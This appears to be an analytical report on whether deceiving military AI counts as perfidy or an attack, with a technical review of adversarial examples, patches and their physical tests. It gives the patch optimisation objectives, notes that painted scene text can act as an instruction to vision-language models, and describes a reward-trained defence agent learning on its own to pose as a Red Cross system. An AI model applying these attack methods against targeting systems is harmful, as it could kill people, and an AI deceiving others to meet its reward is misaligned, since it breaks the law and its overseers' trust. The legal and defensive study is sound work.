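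Price argues mainly from the text of Article 37, where the "adversary" is someone an attacker can kill, injure or capture, which rules out a computer. A computer also doesn't believe anything. The pacemaker checked whether the update met certain conditions and installed it. The criminal rules are more explicit. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes require the accused to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", and the American rule for military commissions uses the same phrase.

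Price also thinks extending the rule would be a mistake. Armies may legally use enemy passwords and countersigns because each army is responsible for guarding its own. Price would treat military computers the same way. On this view, the ban on perfidy protects trust between enemies and doesn't extend to an army's confidence in its own software.

The strongest objection, which Price acknowledges, is that a small technical detail becomes decisive. The killing is perfidy if the patient has to approve the update on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs it automatically, although the same person dies from the same trick. Price replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that killing a lawful target without deceiving anyone does not make communication between people less credible. This reply works better for the pacemaker than for the convoy. The surveillance system in the ambush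 has a label for medical vehicles because the law requires its owner to spare them, whereas a pacemaker does not check whether an update has protected status under the law of war.

Two of the three scholars behind the convoy example used to be closer to Price. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) preferred the view that nobody can fool a machine, since it only executes its programming, but added that perfidy would be easier to argue if the deception led a human operator to cancel a strike. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, published in August 2025, Velenczei (2025) wrote that perfidy presupposes an actor capable of subjective reliance and that AI lacks this capacity, but less than a year later both scholars endorsed the opposite conclusion.

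William Boothby, one of the main contributors to the Tallinn Manual, has been more cautious. His slides about his book on the subject, *AI Warfare and the Law* (Boothby, 2025), list the meaning of "think, confidence, belief" among the project's continuing difficulties, next to a warning about anthropomorphising. Velenczei describes an example of Boothby's in which a weapon is programmed to hold fire for a white flag and an enemy abuses this to attack. The enemy has plainly invited confidence, but it is unclear whether anything on the other side could have had confidence.

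### Judging reliance by what the system does

White and colleagues propose to judge reliance by its effects. On their functional reading, deceiving a machine is perfidy if it meets four conditions:

- the deceiver simulates a sign of protected status;
- the deception is designed to exploit the enemy's recognition software, whether or not it also deceives people;
- the enemy's system responds as the law requires, for example by withholding fire;
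- the deceiver exploits that restraint to harm people.

The intent must belong to the humans who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system. The law should treat the deceived software as an extension of the human decision it stood in for, so it does not matter that the software had no beliefs.

The convoy meets all four conditions. On the human reading, whether the ambush is perfidy depends on how the defenders organised their command post. If an officer saw "medical" on a screen and agreed to hold fire, the codes deceived a person, and the ambush is perfidy on both readings. If the weapon system accepted the label automatically, it is perfidy only on the functional reading. It seems odd for the lawfulness of the attackers' conduct to depend on the enemy's staffing, since they do the same thing in both cases and may not know which applies.

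The functional reading is harder to defend in criminal court because the Elements of Crimes contain the phrase "one or more persons". To convict the attackers of perfidy, the International Criminal Court's judges would have to accept that deceiving an army's software also deceives the people who rely on it. Article 37 does not contain the phrase, so a state could still reasonably maintain that the ambush broke the Protocol.

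Even if perfidy requires deceiving a human, the ambush may violate the separate ban on misusing protective emblems, signs and signals. That ban applies even when nobody is killed and no human is deceived. If the transponder codes count as protected signals, the attackers broke the ban as soon as they transmitted them.

### A signal that no person would recognise

White and colleagues then replace the medical codes with a signal that a human radio operator would hear only as static. The attackers have discovered that the enemy's classifier associates this signal with medical convoys. The signal is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a classifier get it wrong.

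On the human reading, this is not perfidy if the weapons respond automatically, and the emblem rules probably do not cover it either. An older example from Henderson and colleagues shows how narrow those rules are. In it, an army alters its enemy's targeting database so that a military headquarters appears as a hospital. They consider this perfidy only if the headquarters directly plans and executes operations to kill, injure or capture. Otherwise they doubt that it is unlawful, unless the database marks hospitals with a picture of the protected emblem. Noise contains no emblem, so using it to pass as an ambulance may be lawful.

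On the functional reading, using the noise is perfidy provided that the attackers designed it to obtain a protected classification and then exploited that classification. The obvious objection is that Article 37 requires an act "inviting" confidence. A white flag is an invitation because both sides know what it means, whereas nobody agreed that a certain kind of static means "ambulance". On this view, using the noise is closer to jamming a radar, which is a lawful ruse.

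The better answer depends on what the ban is meant to protect. If it protects the shared meaning of signs, the noise does no damage, since soldiers can trust a red cross as much as before. But the noise is about as harmful as a false emblem if the ban protects the people those signs are supposed to save. After the ambush, the defenders would probably make their system less likely to classify a convoy as medical, which would put the next real ambulance in more danger. The second view fits the purpose of the rule better, although it stretches the meaning of "inviting".

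The deceiver may not know which label the classifier assigned. Suppose that an army issues its soldiers with patterned sunglasses and finds that an enemy's autonomous tank ignores anyone who wears them. The army cannot tell whether the tank classifies the soldiers as bushes, which would be camouflage, or as Red Cross staff, who are protected. Kwik distinguishes an opponent who deliberately obtains a protected label from one who would accept any label except "soldier", and thinks that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish for the former. It remains unsettled whether an army can commit perfidy by obtaining a protected label unwittingly. The definition of perfidy requires intent to betray, which suggests that it cannot, at least until it learns what the label is, so the army has a reason not to find out.

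### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues' main practical argument for their reading is what they call a compliance paradox. The more faithfully an army's systems recognise and respect protected status, the easier they are for an unscrupulous enemy to exploit. If the law allowed this exploitation, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore protective signals. Boothby has noted that machines feel no fear or empathy, which might make them harder to deceive by feigning wounds or distress. White and colleagues reply that the weakness is consistent rule-following, because an enemy can study a system that always applies the same rule.

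False white flags already create this problem among human soldiers, but each one needs a person willing to raise it. If an army finds a signal that deceives one enemy system, it can copy the signal to all its vehicles, and the signal may work on every enemy system running the same software. The share of signals that are false could therefore rise from almost zero to more than half in a day.

Price anticipated much of this in a 2020 article, which describes stickers that people could not see but that an autonomous weapon would classify as a red cross. Price concedes that armies might respond by relaxing the standards in their software. To solve the problem, Price proposes extending the emblem rules to images that a machine would classify as an emblem. That would cover the stickers, but not a pattern that makes a machine classify a soldier as a civilian, because civilians have no emblem.

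The paradox is a prediction about incentives, and White and colleagues offer no case of an army that has weakened its software for this reason. A legal ban would do little against an enemy that ignores it, so a careful army would still need to harden its systems. The argument is strongest for states that generally obey the law and want to know whether they may build such deceptions themselves.

### Proving what the deceiver intended

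Complex software makes the intent to betray harder to prove. A state could claim that its convoy had learned to transmit medical codes as an unforeseen result of training. White and colleagues say that testing such a claim would probably require access to the system, an understanding of what it could do, and knowledge of how its designers made their choices. The state that built the system would have little reason to provide that access or information.

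The excuse might sometimes be true. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, published in Articles of War, Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider software agents that defend military networks and develop their own deceptions. An agent rewarded for reducing attacks may learn, without instruction, to pose as a Red Cross system if doing so reduces attacks from a law-abiding enemy. White and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition, which covers only deliberate bad faith by people. According to Boothby's slides, machines bear no criminal responsibility, and a commander who is unaware of a crime lacks the required intent and knowledge. That leaves command responsibility, which depends on whether the commander should have known.

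Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical evidence, as criminal courts infer a state of mind from conduct. The clearest evidence would be a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an opponent plants during training and later triggers with a chosen signal. Because the opponent controls both the error and its timing, they almost certainly wanted the result.

### Turtles and sentry guns

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) introduces the problem of responsibility with a fictional massacre. An army, Alpha, occupies a small town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns that have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One day the guns kill dozens of civilians walking home from the market, all carrying turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out that morning. The outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Weeks later, its investigators conclude that Alpha's enemy,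 Beta, had 3D-printed the turtles with a pattern that made the guns' software classify them as rifles. Outside the fiction, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already made a turtle figurine that an image classifier mistook for a rifle.

Beta caused Alpha's guns to fire. The law assigns responsibility largely according to who carried out an "attack". An attacker must verify the target, take feasible precautions, and refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A side that merely uses a countermeasure must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh the expected harm against the military gain. If each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, it is possible that neither will make this comparison.

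A figurine is not violent in itself, but neither is computer code, and many lawyers now treat a cyber operation as an attack if it foreseeably causes death, injury or damage. Kwik applies the same test to countermeasures against AI. He lists six military purposes that they could serve:

- hiding troops or equipment, for example with patches that make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank;
- giving troops a protected label, such as Red Cross staff;
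- making a weapon fire on its owner's side;
- turning a weapon on civilians;
- exploiting the rules on targeting, for example by making a surveillance system report dozens of civilians around a military target;
- making the owner lose faith in the system and withdraw it.

The turtles served the fourth purpose directly and the sixth as a result. This kind of deception could require few resources, since Beta needed only a 3D printer and a capable technical team.

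### Five strategies and the opponent's state of mind

Kwik sorts countermeasures into five strategies to decide when a countermeasure is an attack. A "false positive" here means that the weapon treats a non-target as a target, and a "false negative" means that it fails to recognise a real target. In terms taken from criminal law, an opponent acts purposely if the harm is the aim, knowingly if it is virtually certain, and recklessly if it is highly probable. The classification below is from *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, with an added column describing each strategy.

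| Strategy | What the opponent wants | State of mind about harm to the owner's forces | State of mind about harm to civilians | Is it an attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military false positive | The weapon fires on its owner's side | Purposely | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The weapon fires on civilians | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Purposely | Yes |
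| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire, no matter on what | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Knowingly, recklessly or none | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable to the opponent |
| False negative | The weapon spares the opponent's forces | None | None | No, unless one takes a broad view and the effect on the owner's operations is serious enough |
| Random drop | The weapon becomes less accurate in any way | Recklessly or none | Recklessly or none | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable to the opponent |

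Beta handed out the turtle figurines so that Alpha's guns would kill civilians. This is clearly a civilian false positive, and doing so was itself an attack, carried out through Alpha's weapons. Beta also wanted to discredit Alpha, but that makes no difference. Kwik concludes that Beta broke the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians and that those responsible might be liable for a war crime.

Suppose, as a harder case, that Beta needs to move a column of vehicles across a bridge. It paints a pattern on some empty sheds at the edge of a village so that Alpha's drones will detect tanks there and waste their missiles. Beta has nothing against the villagers, but one family lives fifty metres from the sheds. This is an agnostic false positive, and harm to the family is easy to foresee. Under Kwik's table, Beta is carrying out an attack, so it must look for sheds farther from any house and give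 up the plan if the expected harm is excessive compared with the value of saving the column.

Other authorities support the opposite conclusion. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, anyone who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use, according to the degree and duration of that control. If the interference is only partial, responsibility shifts to an opponent who chooses the targets, or who intends strikes on protected people or indiscriminate strikes. Kwik reads the manual as leaving the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner if the opponent only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate. Painting the sheds also looks much like what Boothby calls a "parry", which redirects violence away from its intended object. He argues that someone who parries is not using the enemy's munition as his own weapon.

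Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, is also sceptical. In *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Corn (2026) doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling its weapons, and warns that treating it as control might relieve the enemy of its own duty to take precautions. He points out that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German forces away from the beaches.

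Kwik justifies going further than the Oslo Manual by arguing that even a careful owner often cannot detect this kind of deception in time, so only the deceiver can protect the civilians. This argument is persuasive when a weapon fires automatically, as the sentry guns did. It is less persuasive for the sheds if an operator reviews the drone's images, because a person would see a shed. An inflatable tank in the same place might deceive the operator better, yet lawyers would call it a decoy and therefore a ruse. Kwik's rule would be more consistent if it also covered the inflatable tank, but that would put a new burden on a very old practice.

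Harm is also less foreseeable the longer it takes to occur. If Beta corrupts the training data of a weapon that Alpha may use next month, in a place and manner of Alpha's choosing, Kwik thinks the harm is usually too remote to make Beta the attacker. An opponent might also insert impostor drones into a swarm that coordinates without a central controller, and neither side may be able to predict how the swarm will behave. Kwik classes this as a random drop but admits that it is hard to determine from the table who is responsible. The table is also hard to apply when an opponent manipulates a chatbot that advises an officer, because the officer makes the final decision, and following the advice may or may not have been reasonable.

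### Imaginary human shields

The law forbids using civilians to shield a military target. Beta could instead make Alpha's software detect dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot when the roof is empty. The weapon would then call off the strike, because the estimated harm to civilians would be excessive.

Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, since Beta has put no real civilian in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that civilians live beside the depot. But he accepts that there are reasonable arguments on both sides, and one comes from the compliance paradox. Once Alpha learns that the people on its screens may not exist, it has a reason to discount them, though the next families it sees on a roof may be real. If soldiers at the depot used the pause to kill Alpha's troops, this might even be perfidy under the functional reading, because Beta would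 have exploited a pause that occurred because Alpha's software had classified people as protected.

### Duties that stay with the weapon's owner

Kwik argues that even if the opponent counts as the attacker, the owner must monitor its systems, intervene if they begin to endanger civilians, and make them resilient against deception. The owner should also keep good records, since it is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong. If the owner counts as the attacker, it keeps all of an attacker's duties despite the enemy's misconduct, just as it would if the enemy used human shields.

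Kwik holds the owner responsible only for deceptions that the owner could both foresee and identify, and both conditions are open to dispute. Researchers had published the real turtle years before Kwik wrote his scenario, so Alpha could hardly say that it could not have foreseen the general danger. Identifying the particular turtles was much harder, because people saw only ordinary figurines. A court might still ask why Alpha let the guns fire without a person checking what the villagers were carrying. Alpha would have had far less of an excuse if it had seen dozens of people die holding the same object and still left the guns running until the next market day.

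## How printed patterns change what an image classifier reports

The people who made the real turtle figurine that a classifier mistook for a rifle exploited a weakness found in neural networks a few years earlier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network report a wrong class of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Changes too slight to notice made one network label a varied set of photographs "ostrich".

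Poor image quality does not explain these errors. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes designed to fool the classifier, with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's strength, made it wrong every time. The researchers suspected that these adversarial examples were rare but scattered so finely that one lay close to almost any image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, based on little more than addition.

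### Why many small changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. For an image x and weights w, the score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an opponent may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

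ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm

where m is the mean absolute weight. Each change can be tiny if n is large enough.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by two steps, which few people would see. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the score can shift by 150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 11.8. In the earlier example, the governor would treat the villager as a combatant if the log-odds rose by 5.14. If the score is in log-odds, a shift of 11.8 raises the certainty that he is a combatant from 0.05 to more than 0.999. A change of one step per value would also be enough, because it can shift the score by about 5.9.

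Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If every weight is 0.01 in size and the opponent moves each value up or down by 2/255 at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is about 0.03, which is 388 times smaller than the shift from a pattern matched to the weights (388 is the square root of the number of values). A classifier can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has matched to its weights.

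### Where real networks depart from the sum

The weight of 0.01 is an assumption, and the size of the shift depends heavily on it. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that engineers normally give a network smaller starting weights the more inputs it has. The shift then grows with the square root of n, so an image with four times as many pixels makes the classifier twice as vulnerable, not four times as the simple formula predicts. For a single layer with 150,528 inputs, the usual starting weights average about 0.002 in size, so the shift would be about 2.4, too small to push the villager's score over the threshold. Training then changes the weights, often making the classifier more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy came with a much steeper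 response to small changes in the input.

A deep network also has many layers with a nonlinear function after each, so a weighted sum that describes its behaviour at one image is only approximate for slightly different images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. Their "fast gradient sign method" calculates how the network's error changes with each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. One such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, but the changes were as large as a quarter of the full brightness range, so people would have noticed them even if they could still read the digits.

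Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption by calculating exactly where a network's response bends along a straight line between two images. They rejected it because the networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the steepness of the response at the original image predicted vulnerability well. These findings can both be right, since the steepness at the original image may be a good guide to how much harm a small change can do even if the response bends on the way to the adversarial example.

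Image networks can be vulnerable even without training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that when a network's weights are random, a single step along the gradient flips its classification with a probability of at least 95%. For typical images, the length of this step is on the order of 1/√n of the image's length as a vector, where n is the number of values in the image. For 150,528 values, that is about a quarter of one per cent, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover networks that use ReLU, a very common activation function with a sharp bend.

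### Patterns that people cannot see

There is a further cause in trained networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) slightly altered small photographs from ten classes so that a standard classifier reported the wrong class for each. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so that a person would see mislabelled pictures, such as a dog marked "cat". They trained new networks on only these photographs and tested them on unaltered ones.

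Networks trained on the wrong labels could still classify ordinary photographs. When the wrong classes were random, a network got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, against 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. When all photographs of a given class received the same wrong label, the figure was 43.7%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they are useful on ordinary images but an opponent can reverse them with a small change. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not prevent it from using them.

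A neural network usually has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show that attackers can exploit this overlap, because changing the evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes in a small artificial task, so that nothing had to overlap, all 1,000 of their attacks failed. They consider superposition sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

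Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, while acknowledging that the field has no consensus. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links the two ideas by arguing that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to pack in. The result for untrained networks suggests that neither idea can be the whole explanation. None of these accounts describes a bug that a programmer could find and remove.

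### From altered pixels to objects in the world

To change individual pixels, an opponent needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. Most opponents of an armed drone can only change what is in front of the camera. They do not control the distance, the angle or the light, and early adversarial examples often stopped working when any of these changed.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by searching for a surface pattern that works on average across many simulated viewing conditions, a method they called "expectation over transformation". For the turtle, these conditions included rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. The search favours patterns that make the classifier report "rifle" in these views and keep the turtle looking similar to the original.

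A pattern designed to work under a wider range of conditions generally has to be more visible, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. In simulation, the classifier reported the chosen class in an average of 96.4% of views of flat images and 83.4% of views of three-dimensional objects, which are a harder case. The method does not guarantee that a pattern will work under conditions the designer left out.

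In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a deliberately conspicuous patch, a brightly coloured sticker that can go anywhere in a scene. In their demonstration, a classifier reported "banana" with 97% confidence for a banana on a table. After they put the sticker on the table, the classifier reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. They optimised the pattern over many background images, positions, sizes and angles so that people could use it without knowing the scene in advance.

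Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits how people set up the task. A photograph may show several things, but the classifier has to give one label, so it learns to find the most prominent item. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective. People can see the patch, but they may take it for art, and often nobody is checking the images.

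### The objective, term by term

Nearly all of these designs solve a version of one problem. The opponent looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[L(f(A(p, x, t)))] + a·N(p) + b·V(p)

- A(p, x, t) is the image x with the pattern placed in it under viewing conditions t, such as angle, scale and brightness.
- f is the classifier or detector, and L measures how far its output is from what the opponent wants.
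- E is the average over many images and viewing conditions.
- N(p) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V(p) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring points in the pattern.
- a and b set how much the two penalties count.

To obtain a chosen class c, the opponent can set L to −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability the classifier assigns to c. L is then small when P(c) is close to 1.

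To hide an object, L has to measure something else. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds vehicles in pictures taken from above. A detector proposes many boxes in an image and gives each an objectness score, which expresses how likely it is that the box contains an object. Their loss for each image is

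max(S) + δ·NPS(P) + γ·TV(P)

where P is the pattern and S stands for the objectness scores with the pattern in place. The loss uses the highest score because one confident box is enough for the detector to find the vehicle. NPS, the non-printability score, corresponds to N above, and TV, or total variation, to V. Woo and Lee assume an opponent with full access to the detector, so their results describe something close to a worst case for its owner.

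The smoothness term matters more the higher the camera is. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used images in which each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. Their decal was two metres wide and 256 points across, so the camera averaged about seven neighbouring points across the width of each pixel, and any finer detail would have been lost.

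Printing has less predictable effects. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure which colours one printer could produce, then restricted their pattern to that range. In simulation, the restriction unexpectedly made the pattern more effective against three of six models that divide an image into labelled regions, and less effective against some other models. Using eleven further patterns, the researchers ruled out their suspicion that the printable colours helped by being fewer or less vivid.

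It is also unclear which viewing conditions are worth simulating. Woo and Lee added snow, rain, fog and changes of light to their training images, and whether this helped depends on the measure. On the vehicle's roof, a pattern trained with weather reduced the objectness score by 54%, compared with 73% for one trained without it. But the detector's overall accuracy, which was 56.2% with no pattern, fell slightly further with weather training, to 4.1% rather than 6.0%. The other placements show the same split. Woo and Lee concluded that adding weather did not help, but only the objectness scores support that.

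### Making an object vanish or making it look like something else

Vanishing and chosen-class patterns affect different predicates of an action filter. In the ethical governor, hiding a tank makes "a lawful target is present" false, so the weapon holds fire. Hiding something that the rules protect, such as the missing cemetery, can let the weapon fire. A chosen-class pattern instead makes the filter treat an object as something else.

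| What the opponent does | What the filter gets wrong | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hides a tank | "A lawful target is present" is false | Wrongful block |
| Hides a protected landmark or a bystander near a lawful target | "A landmark is nearby" is false, or the damage estimate is too low | Wrongful approval |
| Makes a military truck look like an ambulance | "The target is protected" is true | Wrongful block |
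| Makes a villager look like a soldier | "The target is a combatant" is true | Wrongful approval, if the other conditions hold |

Making a classifier report a chosen class is usually harder than causing just any error, because the opponent needs one particular wrong answer out of many. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs each of a printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier failed to recognise the turtle in 98 photographs and reported "rifle" in 82 of those. It failed to recognise the baseball in 90 and reported "espresso" in 59 of those.

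Some classes are harder to imitate than others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and altered it in one step to make a classifier report a class they had chosen. They succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. The owner of a filter would therefore have to test their own classifier to find out whether "ambulance" is easy to imitate.

A filter's rules can make the opponent's task easier, though, because a predicate often covers several of the classifier's classes. When the classifier did not label the turtle a "rifle", its next most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". If the predicate is "the person is armed", most of these labels would serve the opponent as well as "rifle".

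A pattern meant to make an object vanish has to keep working from frame to frame. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a pattern hides a vehicle in 90% of video frames, that the frames are independent, and that one clear detection is enough for the drone to act. The vehicle then has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of staying hidden for 20 frames. A pattern that makes the classifier report a chosen class in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in the same 20. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real frames resemble their neighbours. But a filter that acts on a single frame loses much of the protection that the difficulty of producing a chosen class would otherwise provide.

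The two kinds of pattern may also work differently inside the network. Brown's sticker works by being the most prominent thing in view. Shrestha and colleagues examined which parts of an image supported the label "vehicle" and found that their decal suppressed the evidence in the area it covered without becoming prominent itself. A defence that looks for one unusually prominent region might therefore detect the sticker but miss the decal.

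### Why patterns sometimes work on other models

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that attacks partly transfer from one model to another. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Changes designed for one network caused errors on 5.9% of digits in the other, not much more than the 2.4% caused by random noise of similar strength. When the researchers strengthened the changes, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

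Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. An opponent can fool a model with any large enough change in roughly the right direction. In one of their tests, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

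Work on non-robust features also suggests that any accurate model is likely to pick up brittle but useful patterns if they are present in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on their deliberately mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the cause more directly by training many small networks on artificial data and varying how strongly the evidence for different classes appeared together. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, each network arranged its classes in its own way, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Pairing up the classes raised the figure to 33%. When all the classes were related in a fixed order, the networks arrived at nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks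 transferred. These were toy networks (the illustrated example has seven classes in two dimensions), so the exact figures will not carry over to a drone. But the explanation fits uneven results elsewhere, such as those of Shrestha and colleagues, whose decal had very different effects on different models and no detectable effect when they printed it.

If attacks transfer because models share training data, an owner who starts from a public model or trains on public photographs makes the opponent's work easier, because the opponent can build a close substitute from the same material. Private data or an unusual sensor should help, although none of these experiments tested that. An opponent can also design a pattern to fool several models at once, hoping it will fool another. Brown and colleagues designed a patch against four models and it fooled a fifth, but it had to be much larger than the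 change needed to attack one known image, which can be a single pixel if the image is very small. They also found that a printed patch transferred to some extent to a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

### Text in the scene

Some newer systems replace the image classifier with a model that processes both images and language, so it can read text in a scene. An opponent can therefore try to deceive it by writing words on a sign or a wall, without optimising a pattern. The model may treat the words as evidence and describe a shed with "clinic" painted on it as a clinic. It may also treat them as an instruction from its operator, in which case the text could affect any predicate the model reports and any action it proposes. Wording may also transfer between models more easily than a printed pattern, since models that have learned the same language can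 read the same sign. Human reviewers can read it too, so they are more likely to notice the attempt than if the opponent had used a pattern that looks like decoration. A filter that takes its facts from such a model needs some way to separate text in the scene from its operators' instructions.

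## How well such patterns work outside the laboratory

Researchers usually test a pattern by pasting it into photographs on a computer. Few have printed the pattern and put it in front of a camera, and their results conflict.

### Printed patterns on real cars

Woo and Lee compared three ways of placing their patterns to hide a car from above. The first was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The second was three strips on the ground around the car, each about 3.2 metres long. The third used only the two strips at the sides.

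The simulated tests measured the average objectness reduction rate. If a vehicle scores s without the pattern and ŝ with it, the reduction is (s − ŝ)/s, and the rate is the average over all detected vehicles. This works in simulation because a computer can add a pattern to a photograph without changing anything else. Outdoors, nobody can film the same instant with and without a sheet on the roof, so the tests of printed patterns used the objectness score ratio. This is the average score in frames with the pattern divided by the average score in frames without it. A ratio of 0.2 means that the average score was a fifth as high with the pattern as without it.

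The average percentage reduction can differ from the percentage reduction in the average score. Suppose a pattern lowers one car's score from 0.90 to 0.09 and another's from 0.30 to 0.27. The reductions are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. But the average score falls from 0.60 to 0.18, a ratio of 0.30, or a 70% reduction.

The table compares results for patterns trained without simulated weather to those for a random pattern of the same size. With no pattern, the detector's accuracy was 56.2%. For the printed results, the researchers filmed a street from about 40 metres up.

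| Placement | Score reduction in simulation (random pattern) | Detector accuracy in simulation (random pattern) | Score ratio once printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof | 72.59% (29.06%) | 6.0% (20.0%) | 0.197 to 0.343 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.51% (20.65%) | 7.5% (27.3%) | 0.429 and 0.748 |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.43% (15.66%) | 10.9% (39.7%) | Not reported |

The strips around the car lowered scores most in simulation, but the roof pattern did best when printed. Woo and Lee argue that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement or a change of viewpoint can spoil them. A sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays in view.

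The roof pattern was less dependable at a second site, a car park filmed from a drone at about 60 metres. There the ratios of patterned to unmarked scores were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. If an unmarked car scores 0.95 and the filter needs 0.50 to detect it, a ratio of 0.343 lowers the score to 0.33 and the filter misses the car, while a ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to 0.71 and the filter still detects it. The footage from the two sites had more than 7,000 frames but only three cars, so the results may depend heavily on those cars. The results may also be older than they look, because the caption to the printed results cites a 2022 paper by Andrew Du and colleagues.

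### Twenty-one photographs and no success

Shrestha and colleagues published a less encouraging result for attackers in September 2026. They printed their decal at reduced size, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it from the same position. A small model close to the camera fills as much of the picture as a real vehicle far away, so each photograph corresponds to a particular height above a full-size vehicle. In 21 of the 24 pairs, that height fell within the range the researchers had simulated. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the decal.

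No successes in 21 attempts does not mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

which is the upper bound that Shrestha and colleagues report, with 95% confidence. Their simulated rate for views from almost directly overhead was 0.121, just inside the bound. If 0.121 were also the true rate for printed decals, a run of 21 failures would still happen about 7% of the time.

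Even this bound may be too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the bound to about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need around a hundred usable pairs to distinguish a rate of 0.121 from zero, and they warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. The decal's only success was in one of the three pairs they excluded because the camera was too close.

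In their simulations, the decal fooled one of the models they had used to design it on 69.1% of vehicles from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but on only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate also fell as the camera moved to the side, from 28.9% within ten degrees of overhead to zero beyond sixty degrees.

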